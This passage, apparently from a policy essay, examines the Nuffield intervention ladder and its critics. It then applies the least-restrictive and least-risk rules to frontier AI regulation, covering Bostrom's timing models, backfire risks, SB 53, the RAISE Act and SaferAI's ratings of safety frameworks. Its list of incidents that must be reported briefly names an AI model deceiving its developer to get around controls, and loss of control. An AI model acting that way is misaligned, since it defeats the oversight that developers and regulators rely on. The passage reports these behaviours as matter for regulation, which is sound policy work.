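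The two passages can be reconciled more simply. A surgeon needs a better reason to operate than to prescribe tablets, but avoiding scars isn't the surgeon's only concern. Morten Byskov's *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* makes this reply more exact by adding a *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") clause. Officials first consider effectiveness, feasibility, fairness, well-being and equality, and only then choose the measure that restricts freedom least. Giubilini quotes a similar rule that Saghai proposed in 2014, to choose the least restrictive of the measures that are equal in the other relevant respects.

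The clause removes the contradiction, but it means the ladder applies to far fewer choices. Dawson points out that other things are seldom equal, because a change in freedom nearly always changes something else too. Suppose a government is worried about rising alcohol use and has good evidence that information will make no difference. A higher tax on alcohol might work, but it would hit poorer drinkers harder. Limits on opening hours and places of sale might be more effective, and fairer because they affect people more equally, although they are a rung above the tax. These options differ in their effects and their fairness as well as in how much freedom they take away, so other things are not equal and the ladder does not settle the choice.

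The 2007 report contains a similar conflict. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted that information campaigns, such as nutrition labels and anti-smoking adverts, can widen health gaps because better-off people are more likely to act on the advice. It also cited evidence that bans on smoking in public places narrow those gaps. Ranking by intrusiveness therefore favours a leaflet over a ban, even though the ban is better for equality. The working party called weighing total health against equality a political decision, and the ladder does not help with it.

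Dawson also thinks the diagram fixes attention on freedom and makes officials less likely to give other values enough weight. He says the working party should have foreseen how the coalition government would use it. The evidence that the diagram has this effect is mixed. Ministers and the House of Lords committee drew opposite lessons from it, and a government that liked voluntary deals would probably have found another justification for them.

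Dawson prefers the image of a sound-mixing desk, on which each lever represents a value and moving one may mean adjusting the others. That is a fair picture of policymaking, but it doesn't show officials where to set the levers or who has to justify moving them. The ladder at least puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the stricter measure.

### Rungs out of order

Dawson also doubts that the rungs are in the right order, even for someone who cares only about freedom. A cycle lane is on the third rung, above a leaflet on the second. The lane costs more money, but it takes no option away from anyone and gives cyclists a new one. Information is often part of what enables a choice, so these two rungs are hard to separate. Changed defaults, incentives and disincentives also overlap, since a payment or a tax can change a default. Dawson asks why taxing tobacco is worse than paying smokers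 to quit, if measures are objectionable because they push people in a particular direction.

The ladder does not consistently rank measures by how much the state does, although the working party described it as running from "individual freedom and responsibility towards state intervention". That standard would explain why building a cycle lane ranks above printing a leaflet, but it would apply only to the lower rungs, because the upper rungs are ranked by how much freedom the state takes away. Even the lower rungs are out of order by that standard. A national system for detecting disease outbreaks takes far more work than a leaflet, yet the ladder puts it at the very bottom.

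Taxes and payments are easier to tell apart. A smoker who turns down a payment to quit is no worse off than before the offer, whereas one who keeps smoking despite a tax is poorer. Someone else has to fund the payment, though, and a large enough sum may be hard for a very poor person to refuse.

How much freedom a tax takes away also depends on who pays it. Dawson doubts that a tobacco tax interferes with liberty at all, unless it is so high that an average person can no longer afford to smoke. Byskov points out that heavy financial pressure in effect removes options from people with little money. In his example, a fine for missing regular check-ups may leave less affluent parents or patients with no real choice. Byskov's view is more convincing, because average income doesn't show what the poorest smoker can afford. The same tax can be a disincentive for some people and nearly a ban for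 others, so it has no single place on the ladder.

Dawson suspects that defaults rank below incentives on the ladder because the working party assumed that a "nudge", which steers people without forbidding anything, interferes less than money does. Looking back after ten years, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics acknowledged that people may resent a nudge as manipulation even when it doesn't stop them from doing anything they want to do. A drinker can see a tax on the price list, but a diner who gets salad instead of chips may never notice that someone else made the choice. Someone who minds manipulation more than expense would rank the default above the tax.

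All of Dawson's examples come from the first six rungs. They do not weaken the claim that taking an option away restricts people more than raising its price does, or that confining a patient restricts him more than removing an ingredient from his food. The order is therefore reasonably sound at the top, but the lower rungs are better treated as roughly equal, so officials can choose among them on cost and results. Strathern's working party treated the first four rungs of its donation ladder this way.

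### Trivial or too strict

Dawson also objects to the principle of the least restrictive alternative itself, in both Gostin's and Upshur's versions. If officials settle the goal first, the principle only forbids them to restrict people more than the goal requires, and Dawson asks why anyone would want to restrict people more than that. If officials have to try the milder measures first, protecting freedom takes priority over almost everything else, and the government ends up "crawling up the rungs of the ladder as policy failure follows policy failure".

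The first version rules out only pointless restrictions, but it is not trivial, because governments do sometimes restrict people more than they need to. Australia's long bans on protest are a plausible case, if small outdoor marches with masks would have been safe enough. The 2007 working party explained that politicians need to be seen to be doing something, and may have to choose between a measure that is immediately popular but ineffective and a less appealing one that is more likely to work. Its example was the discussion of banning junk food, which seemed popular with voters and could have diverted attention from more promising strategies.

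Dawson's better objection is that a government that wants a stricter measure can pick a goal that only that measure meets. In the outbreak example, moving the threshold from 50% to 70% was enough to make a stay-at-home order "necessary" when officials considered each measure alone. The ladder does not prevent this. Officials can reduce the danger by publishing the goal, with reasons, before they compare measures. A minister could still publish a self-serving goal, but opponents could then attack it directly.

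The Council rejected the stricter version in 2011, when Whittall said that evaluation cannot always start at the bottom of the ladder. Dawson thinks a picture of a ladder still naturally suggests starting there, because people climb ladders from the bottom. He is probably right, since even the professional ethicists Bradfield and Giubilini read it that way.

### Measures that add freedom

The bottom rung of the ladder is doing nothing, and every step up from there appears to reduce autonomy. Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, object that this implies people are most autonomous when the state leaves them alone. They call this an extreme "negative liberty" view, where negative liberty means the absence of interference. They prefer richer accounts of autonomy and propose a two-sided ladder, on which a measure can either enhance or diminish autonomy. They add that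 some measures belong on the positive side even under Mill's classic version of negative liberty. They read Mill as holding that the purpose of social institutions was to promote liberty in the sense of "reflective self‐determination". A lesson that helps people judge a health claim for themselves would serve that purpose.

Byskov's example is a subsidy for voluntary vaccination, an incentive that would be on the ladder's fifth rung. Before the subsidy, people on low incomes could not afford the vaccine. A defender of the ladder might say that the subsidy still steers people, and that it adds only positive freedom (the means to do something), not freedom from interference. Byskov replies that it would be absurd to call these people free to choose whether to vaccinate when vaccination was not an option for them. He does not claim that every measure adds freedom, since fining poor parents who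 do not vaccinate their children would make them less free.

The working party had accepted most of the premises of this argument. It wrote that cost, access, education or social background puts many apparent choices out of some people's reach, that much of what looks like choice is habit, and that manufacturers, planners and advertisers decide many choices in advance. None of that appears in the diagram, so this objection largely succeeds. The ladder can still be used to make officials justify restrictions, but a measure that only adds options just has to be worth the money.

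A two-sided ladder has its own problems, since many measures belong on both sides. A ban on smoking in pubs takes an option away from smokers and gives bar staff clean air to work in. To put the ban on one side, someone has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and the resulting position doesn't show who lost. The positive side would also be open to abuse. Because nicotine is addictive, a minister could present a total ban on cigarettes, one of the harshest possible measures, as increasing smokers' autonomy by freeing them from addiction. The 2007 ladder places a ban near the top however its supporters describe it. It would be safer to record gains and losses of freedom separately, without combining them.

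### Counting freedoms and weighing them

Wood's football crowd and political march show a further weakness, which Byskov explains by distinguishing two ways to measure a restriction. The quantitative way is to count the options a measure removes or discourages. By this standard, keeping the carrier of an infectious disease away from work is less restrictive than keeping him away from both work and friends. The qualitative way is to ask which freedoms the measure affects. The freedom to care for one's children matters more than the freedom to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, although each might count as one freedom.

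Byskov draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who thought it odd to say that a person choosing among three options she finds "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" is as free as one choosing among three she finds "good", "excellent" and "superb". The alternative measure comes from Sen's capability approach. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something, without obstacles in the way. A functioning is a capability that a person has used. Someone with the money for a ticket, access to an airport and nobody to stop her has the capability to travel, even if she never does.

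Byskov argues that the least restrictive measure is the one that best protects the capabilities that matter. He would put a few on a universal list, such as access to healthcare, proper nutrition and adequate housing, while the rest depend on people's circumstances. Isolation restricts a disabled person who relies on relatives for care more than someone who can look after herself, unless officials arrange other care. Circumstances also matter for measures meant to enable choice. Regular health checks at a local clinic are of little value to people who cannot get there, so the state has to pay for transport or visit them at home.

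This way of measuring can change the order of the rungs. Byskov compares an awareness campaign about obesity, a tax on junk food and a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions. Someone who counts options would prefer the campaign, even if it worked less well. Someone who weighs the value of those options might reject the tax because it falls harder on poorer people, but accept the ban, on the assumption that buying a sugary drink is not a valuable choice in itself. She might also object to the campaign, because it does nothing about weak willpower or low income and so leaves many people no more able to live healthily. She would then prefer a measure on the seventh rung to measures on the sixth and the second.

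Byskov answers two objections. The first is that the amount of choice matters too. He agrees, but says restrictiveness cannot be reduced to the amount. The second is that people who count options also care about equality and other values. He replies that if they consider those other values first, their position is no longer quantitative, and if they do not, they are back to protecting the largest number of options. The first part of this reply seems too quick, because an official could put effectiveness and equality first and still measure the remaining loss of freedom by counting options.

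The Nuffield ladder also probably does not rank measures by how many options they remove, since it puts removing a single ingredient from food above charging every driver who enters a city. It ranks measures by how they act on choice, whether by informing, pricing or forbidding. Byskov responds to the objection that the Council did not have counting in mind by arguing that the ladder still implies that more choice is better than less, and that counting is the best reading of it. His main criticism, that the ladder ignores the value of what people lose, does not depend on that reading.

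The harder problem is who decides which freedoms are valuable. Byskov says that his account needs a theory of valuable capabilities, but leaves open whether that theory should be universal or local. His own example shows the danger, since many people would say that a sweet drink with lunch is one of the day's pleasures and that its value is for them to judge. An official who may declare some freedoms unimportant has the kind of power that the ladder was supposed to check. Still, ignoring value produces the result that Wood objected to, and some cases are easy, since few people would consider choosing a washing liquid as important as visiting a dying parent. A workable compromise is to keep the rungs but require stronger justification when a measure affects a freedom on a short published list. Byskov does not settle whether his account is compatible with the ladder.

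### The stairway

*Ladders and stairs* (Paetkau, 2024) is concerned mainly with the measures the ladder leaves out, whereas the other objections concern how it measures a restriction. Paetkau argues that the ladder exaggerates personal responsibility and the importance of changing individual behaviour. In his view, this obscures the social determinants of health (the conditions in which people live and work) and leads officials to overlook measures that might have been effective. His case study is vaccine hesitancy among healthcare workers, and mandates to overcome it.

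Bradfield and Giubilini's ladder for the same group supports his point. Every rung, from education to forced vaccination, is something a hospital does to the worker. If staff were refusing the vaccine because they could not afford to lose a day's pay to side effects, the obvious remedy would be paid leave, but the ladder has no rung for it.

The original ladder is less narrow. It includes cycle lanes and free school fruit, which change people's surroundings, and rules on ingredients, which bind manufacturers. The higher rungs also tend to demand less of individuals. According to a blog post from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), a tobacco health warning helps only people who read it and act on it, whereas a smoke-free law protects everyone in the room, which usually makes it better at reducing health inequalities. So an official who chose measures from higher rungs would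 rely less on personal responsibility. The criticism is most accurate about the lower rungs, where English obesity policy mostly stayed. Theis and White also could not place more than half of the policies they counted on any rung.

Paetkau proposes replacing the ladder with an "intervention stairway" that also includes systemic factors and is meant to show more accurately who is responsible for improving health. The Journal of Medical Ethics published his article with five commentaries in October 2024.

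Johnson (2024) replies that, as the paper's title puts it, *Systemic intervention can be intrusive, too*. Fluoridation, for example, changes the water supply and requires no action from anyone, but it is very hard to avoid, which is why Krebs's working party treated it as a problem of consent. A low-traffic zone or a building code can likewise constrain people who never agreed to it. Calling a measure systemic identifies where it acts, but officials still need to work out how much it restricts people and whether the benefit justifies the restriction. Paetkau also calls considerations of intrusiveness critical.

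In *Playing twister on the stairs* (2024), Dawson agreed that the ladder assumes a narrow range of policy options, but instead thought that Paetkau's diagnosis did not go far enough and that the stairway was "more confusing than helpful". This fits his earlier view that the ladder should be discarded rather than extended. Paetkau replied to the commentaries in *The intervention stairway* (2024), defending and clarifying the proposal.

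Paetkau is right that the choice of candidates matters, whether or not the stairs replace the ladder. The necessity test can pick only from the measures that officials have listed, so if nobody thought of the mildest measure that works, the test can't select it. A different diagram won't guarantee a complete list either. Officials can get a better list by asking people outside the department, including those whom the measures would affect, what else might solve the problem.

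### What a redesigned ladder must specify

Anyone who redraws the ladder needs to state:

- what the rungs measure, and which other considerations, such as cost, fairness and effect on health, officials have to assess separately;
- whose freedom counts, and how the ranking treats a measure that barely affects some people and leaves others with no choice;
- which freedoms deserve extra protection, and who decided that;
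- where a measure adds freedom as well as removing it, with the gains and losses shown side by side;
- which rungs have a firm order and which are roughly level;
- the goal and the threshold for success, fixed before anyone compares the measures;
- how officials drew up the list of options, and whether it includes changes to the conditions in which people live and work.

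## What an AI ladder should rank: restriction or remaining risk

A ladder for AI could rank measures by intrusiveness, as the Nuffield ladder does, or by remaining risk, the probability of catastrophe after a measure is in place. These rankings address different problems, which can have different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. They look like the same list in reverse order because people expect the strictest measure to be the safest.

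### Two problems and their formulas

A regulator who follows the principle of the least restrictive alternative starts with a limit on risk. Let I(m) stand for the intrusiveness of a measure m, as before, P(m) for its remaining risk and L for the limit. The least-restrictive rule is:

Choose the measure m with the lowest I(m) among those for which P(m) ≤ L.

This is the public-health rule with its effectiveness threshold expressed differently. If doing nothing leaves a risk of 10%, requiring a measure to remove at least four percentage points is the same as setting L at 6%.

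A version of this rule already exists for safety tests of AI models. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as effective. The burden includes the cost of building the test and any interference with the company's business or its users' experience. If the more burdensome of two tests is slightly more informative, someone has to judge whether the difference matters. If it doesn't, only the less burdensome test counts as necessary.

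The necessity condition on AI risk poses a different problem. It requires a certain level of benefits and looks for the least dangerous way to get them. Let B(m) stand for the benefits of an option and F for the benefit floor, the smallest amount that counts as securing "the same benefits". The least-risk rule is:

Choose the option m with the lowest P(m) among those for which B(m) ≥ F.

Under the least-restrictive rule, an option "works" if it keeps risk within a limit, whatever its benefits. Under the least-risk rule, it works if it provides a minimum level of benefit, however intrusive it is. So someone who objects that a halt to AI development wouldn't work could mean either that it would fail to prevent a catastrophe or that it would sacrifice too much in medicines and growth.

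### Three options with invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented. Intrusiveness is scored from 0 to 10, and only the order of the scores matters. Benefits are what people would enjoy if no catastrophe happened, with unrestricted development set at 100.

| Option | Intrusiveness | Probability of catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Licensing | 4 | 5% | 90 |
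| Halt | 9 | 2% | 30 |

Under the least-restrictive rule, a risk limit of 6% rules out unrestricted development. Licensing and a halt both qualify, and the regulator chooses licensing because it is less restrictive. With a limit of 3%, only the halt qualifies, and with a limit of 1%, no option does.

Under the least-risk rule, a benefit floor of 95 leaves only unrestricted development, which then counts as the "least risky option that works" even though it is the most dangerous option in the table. With a floor of 80, licensing also qualifies and is safer. With a floor of 25, all three qualify and the halt is the safest.

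A developer who insists on benefits of 95 and a regulator who won't accept more than a 6% risk can therefore choose different options from the same table without either making a mistake. The developer can even truthfully say that no safer option would secure the same benefits. This is the AI version of Dawson's complaint that a government can pick a goal that only its favourite measure meets. The least-restrictive rule has a weakness too, because at a 6% limit it gives the halt no credit for being three percentage points safer than licensing. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that difference amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

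Officials can apply the risk limit and the benefit floor together. With a floor of 80, a limit of 6% leaves only licensing. Lowering the limit to 3% leaves no options, so officials have to relax the limit or the floor, or find another option.

Anyone looking for the least risky option that still works should rank the options by remaining risk. A separate column should show how intrusive each option is, because a government should give people reasons for taking away their choices, and because intrusiveness can be used to decide between options that are about equally safe.

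### Choosing the limit and the floor

Other industries set far stricter risk limits than those in the example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Either standard would rule out all three options in the table.

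The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that each company should incur less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at 1% all year would run a total risk of about 11%. Four such companies, if their risks were independent, would together run a risk of about 38%. Häggström warned that risk accumulates in the same way over successive releases. A risk limit is therefore hard to interpret unless it covers a stated period and all developers together.

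Regulators also have to estimate the risk before they can enforce a limit. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates highly unreliable and worry that a limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise building in a margin of safety. In the example, a regulator with a 6% limit who thought each estimate might be two points too low would treat the risk under licensing as 7% and choose the halt.

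The benefit floor is at least as contentious. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that going without superintelligence is not a safe baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligent AI that went well would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone at once is below about 97%, since even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be about 33%.

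This calculation has no separate risk limit, so a large enough benefit can justify almost any danger. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. In his more detailed models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the technology exists, to make it safer.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, assumes that they care mainly about their own well-being, and never mentions consent, which for Häggström would mean the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves future generations aside, but the objection about consent stands. Bostrom is still right that delay harms people, so a benefit floor near zero also needs a defence.

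People also have to survive to enjoy AI's benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people who want AI's abundance "need to avoid the risks involved". Multiplying each option's benefits in the table by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 90 for unrestricted development, 85.5 for licensing and 29.4 for the halt, which leaves the order unchanged. But if unrestricted development carried a 75% risk of catastrophe, its figure would fall to 25, below the halt's.

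In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that promises both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to let no advance in capability arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline stands for a country's lead over its rivals. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research, and nobody knows how productive the safety research will be.

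In the main scenario, the final model's risk without protection would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. That takes about 17 months if all computing power goes to safety. The company has at most 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

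One plan in the model puts all computing power into safety first, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. The plan would therefore meet a benefit floor of 80% over five years but not over two, so a floor needs a stated period, just as a risk limit does. Gan took the scenario's figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements, so they are more useful for understanding how the trade-off works than for estimating its size.

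### Who loses options and who bears the risk

A tax on cigarettes restricts smokers mostly for their own good. With AI, the people who lose options and the people at risk are largely different groups. A licensing rule or a halt stops developers from building or selling some models and users from having them. A catastrophe would fall on everyone, including people who have never used AI.

Mill's harm principle therefore supports restricting AI more readily than restricting diet or smoking. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics applied the principle even to people only suspected of having a severe infectious disease, so the harm does not have to be certain. Most restrictions on AI would also apply to companies, which by Baldwin's reasoning have a weaker claim to be left alone than individuals do.

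The comparison is limited because doctors know from long experience how infections spread, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and estimates of its probability are personal judgements. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also noted that harm to others is usually necessary to justify coercion but not sufficient, since the burdens of intervening may be too great. A developer could therefore accept Mill's principle and still argue that a halt is disproportionate.

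*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* makes the stronger claim that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against grave harm. Lawyers still dispute exactly what that principle requires, so a court might not agree. Häggström reaches a similar practical conclusion by putting the burden on developers to show before release that the risk is small.

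Users are harder to fit into Mill's scheme than developers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form harms nobody, and loses the service only because the state has restricted its maker. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 10% risk for herself. Mill's principle gives her no right to impose it on her neighbours, but she could fairly complain if a government blocked a treatment that would have saved her. Her loss is a reason against the restriction, though not a decisive one.

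### Risks that the measures create

A measure can reduce one danger and add another, as the cycling course in Australia did. For small probabilities, the remaining risk is roughly a sum:

P(m) = U(m) + K(m)

U(m) is the risk that measure m leaves in place, and K(m) is the backfire risk that it creates. Four kinds of backfire matter most for AI.

Enforcing a strict limit on AI can concentrate power, because the government needs the means to inspect and stop people. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands often requires centralised power, and they prefer measures that strengthen defences where possible. Bostrom fears that a control apparatus built to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight.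 But a race without rules can also concentrate power in whichever company or country wins, so only the additional concentration that a measure causes should count against it.

If one country stops, less careful actors may continue the work in secret or in less cooperative states. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Chinese companies that responded to American limits on chip exports by developing models that needed less computing power. Supporters of an international halt can fairly reply that this is a reason to include more countries. But tighter worldwide enforcement also means giving more power to those who enforce the halt, so reducing this danger can increase the danger of concentrated power.

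Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause in training, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the models in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recognises that capabilities can still improve through algorithms if a treaty limits only computing power. Restricting research as well would make the leap smaller, but the measure would be more intrusive.

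Advanced AI might protect people from pandemics, war or other catastrophes, and a delay postpones that protection. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that such dangers could make it rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent, but called any such estimate very speculative. On this reasoning, waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of surviving AI faster than other dangers reduce the odds of surviving the wait. Suppose a year's delay cuts the AI risk from 10% to 8%. The chance of survival rises from 90% to 92%, a relative gain of about 2.2%, so the delay is worthwhile unless the other catastrophes that AI would have prevented have more than a 2.2% chance of ending humanity that year, which seems very high. If a further year of safety research would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the comparison is much closer.

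Backfire can change the choice in the three-option example. Suppose the halt's 2% leaves out backfire, and development moving abroad adds five percentage points. The halt then has a remaining risk of 7%, against 5% for licensing. It also restricts people more and delivers less, so neither rule would choose it at any limit or floor. If backfire added less than three points, the halt would still be the safest option.

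These dangers are plausible, and Bostrom names more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, including a public backlash after a pause that came too early. He gives no probabilities, though, so the total risk could still be small. He also thinks the danger depends on the kind of pause. A leading company that slows down on its own needs no enforcement agency, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up, though that may take only a few months.

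People who discount backfire often start from a much higher estimate of the risk of unrestricted development. If that development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a halt that leaves a 2% risk and adds 20 points of backfire is still far safer. If the chance is 3%, a halt that leaves 2% and adds even two points is worse than doing nothing. Much of the disagreement about backfire is therefore about how dangerous AI would be without the measure.

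Milder measures can backfire too. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risks. Officials who take the paperwork as proof of safety might then allow a model they would otherwise have stopped.

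## AI measures that leave developers free to build

Most of the frontier AI law in place in December 2026 consists of duties to publish, report and register. A company that meets these duties can train and sell any model it likes. The rules therefore rank low on the Nuffield ladder, and they also seem to do well under the least-risk rule, because they preserve almost all of AI's benefits. Their effect on the probability of a catastrophe is harder to judge. A published plan prevents nothing unless somebody reads it and acts on it, and otherwise it is what Bostrom calls safety theater.

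Three American states have passed such laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

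| Law | Start | Incident report due | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

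The American fines are small for these companies, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any large frontier developer. California's lawmakers cut the top fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. New York's lawmakers also lowered their fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

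### Public monitoring

Monitoring is on the bottom rung of the 2007 ladder. For AI, this means a public body tracks what new models can do and how companies handle them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models with the developers' cooperation. New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive companies' reports. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on the office's first full-time employee. In November, the state's attorney general added a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

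One clause of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to register, but not to get a licence, which officials could refuse. The clause looks much stricter than monitoring because it bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. But the statement has to cover only business names, addresses, owners and contact people, not whether the model is safe. Illinois has a similar clause, with yearly renewal and a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement.

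Monitoring reduces risk only indirectly. Officials use it to learn whether other measures work and when milder ones are no longer enough. The selection rule requires an estimate of the risk that would remain under each option, and collecting the evidence for that estimate takes staff with enough expertise to question what a company reports. An office with one full-time employee can't check many of the reports it receives.

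### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's plan for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from its models. Requiring companies to publish one resembles the second rung, providing information, but it also compels the company to provide that information. Theis and White had the same difficulty classifying compulsory calorie labels, which they could have placed on any of three rungs.

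The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

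California requires a description of how the company "approaches" these matters. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them, which is a little firmer. Neither state sets a limit on risk or names a safeguard that every company must have, so in the terms of the least-restrictive rule, each company chooses its own L.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined. This gives the framework some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to make only limited or vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law is unclear on what would count as a violation.

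Their study, from December 2025, is the most detailed look at what companies have promised. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company defines the most risk it will accept. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked every score for consistency.

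Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best performer on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
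|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Most also kept discretion over the biggest decisions, such as whether to pause development.

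A low score partly reflects how young the field is, because the researchers chose a demanding benchmark. They also graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. A company could also score well for thresholds set too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Other graders rank the companies differently. The website AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers graded.

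None of this measures whether a better framework makes a catastrophe less likely, which Stelling and colleagues treat as an assumption. The best argument for publishing frameworks is that it lets outsiders see when a company weakens its own. The final version of xAI's framework, released in August 2025, dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4 had exceeded those thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. Outsiders could notice the change only because both versions were public, but noticing it did not change anything. Six other companies that had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks had published none.

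### Incident reporting

Doctors in many countries must report cases of certain infectious diseases, and incident reporting applies the same idea to AI. It belongs close to the bottom rung, as a form of monitoring in which the company supplies the data. California gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

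The deadlines differ, but the definition of an incident matters more, and it is the same in all three. It covers:

- theft of a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), or tampering with them, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
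- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody has yet been hurt, none of the three laws requires the company to report it. The company does not have to report an AI agent that breaks into another firm's computers and does $50 million of damage but injures nobody, unless the agent also deceived its own developer. California's lawmakers narrowed the definition of a reportable incident on purpose, since the Assembly's analysis lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

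In the AI laws, only the clause on deception requires reports of near misses, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to give early warning. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common and often have the same causes. AI regulators also need reports of smaller events to learn of catastrophes before they happen, and requiring these reports would barely restrict anyone.

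The European rules go further. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

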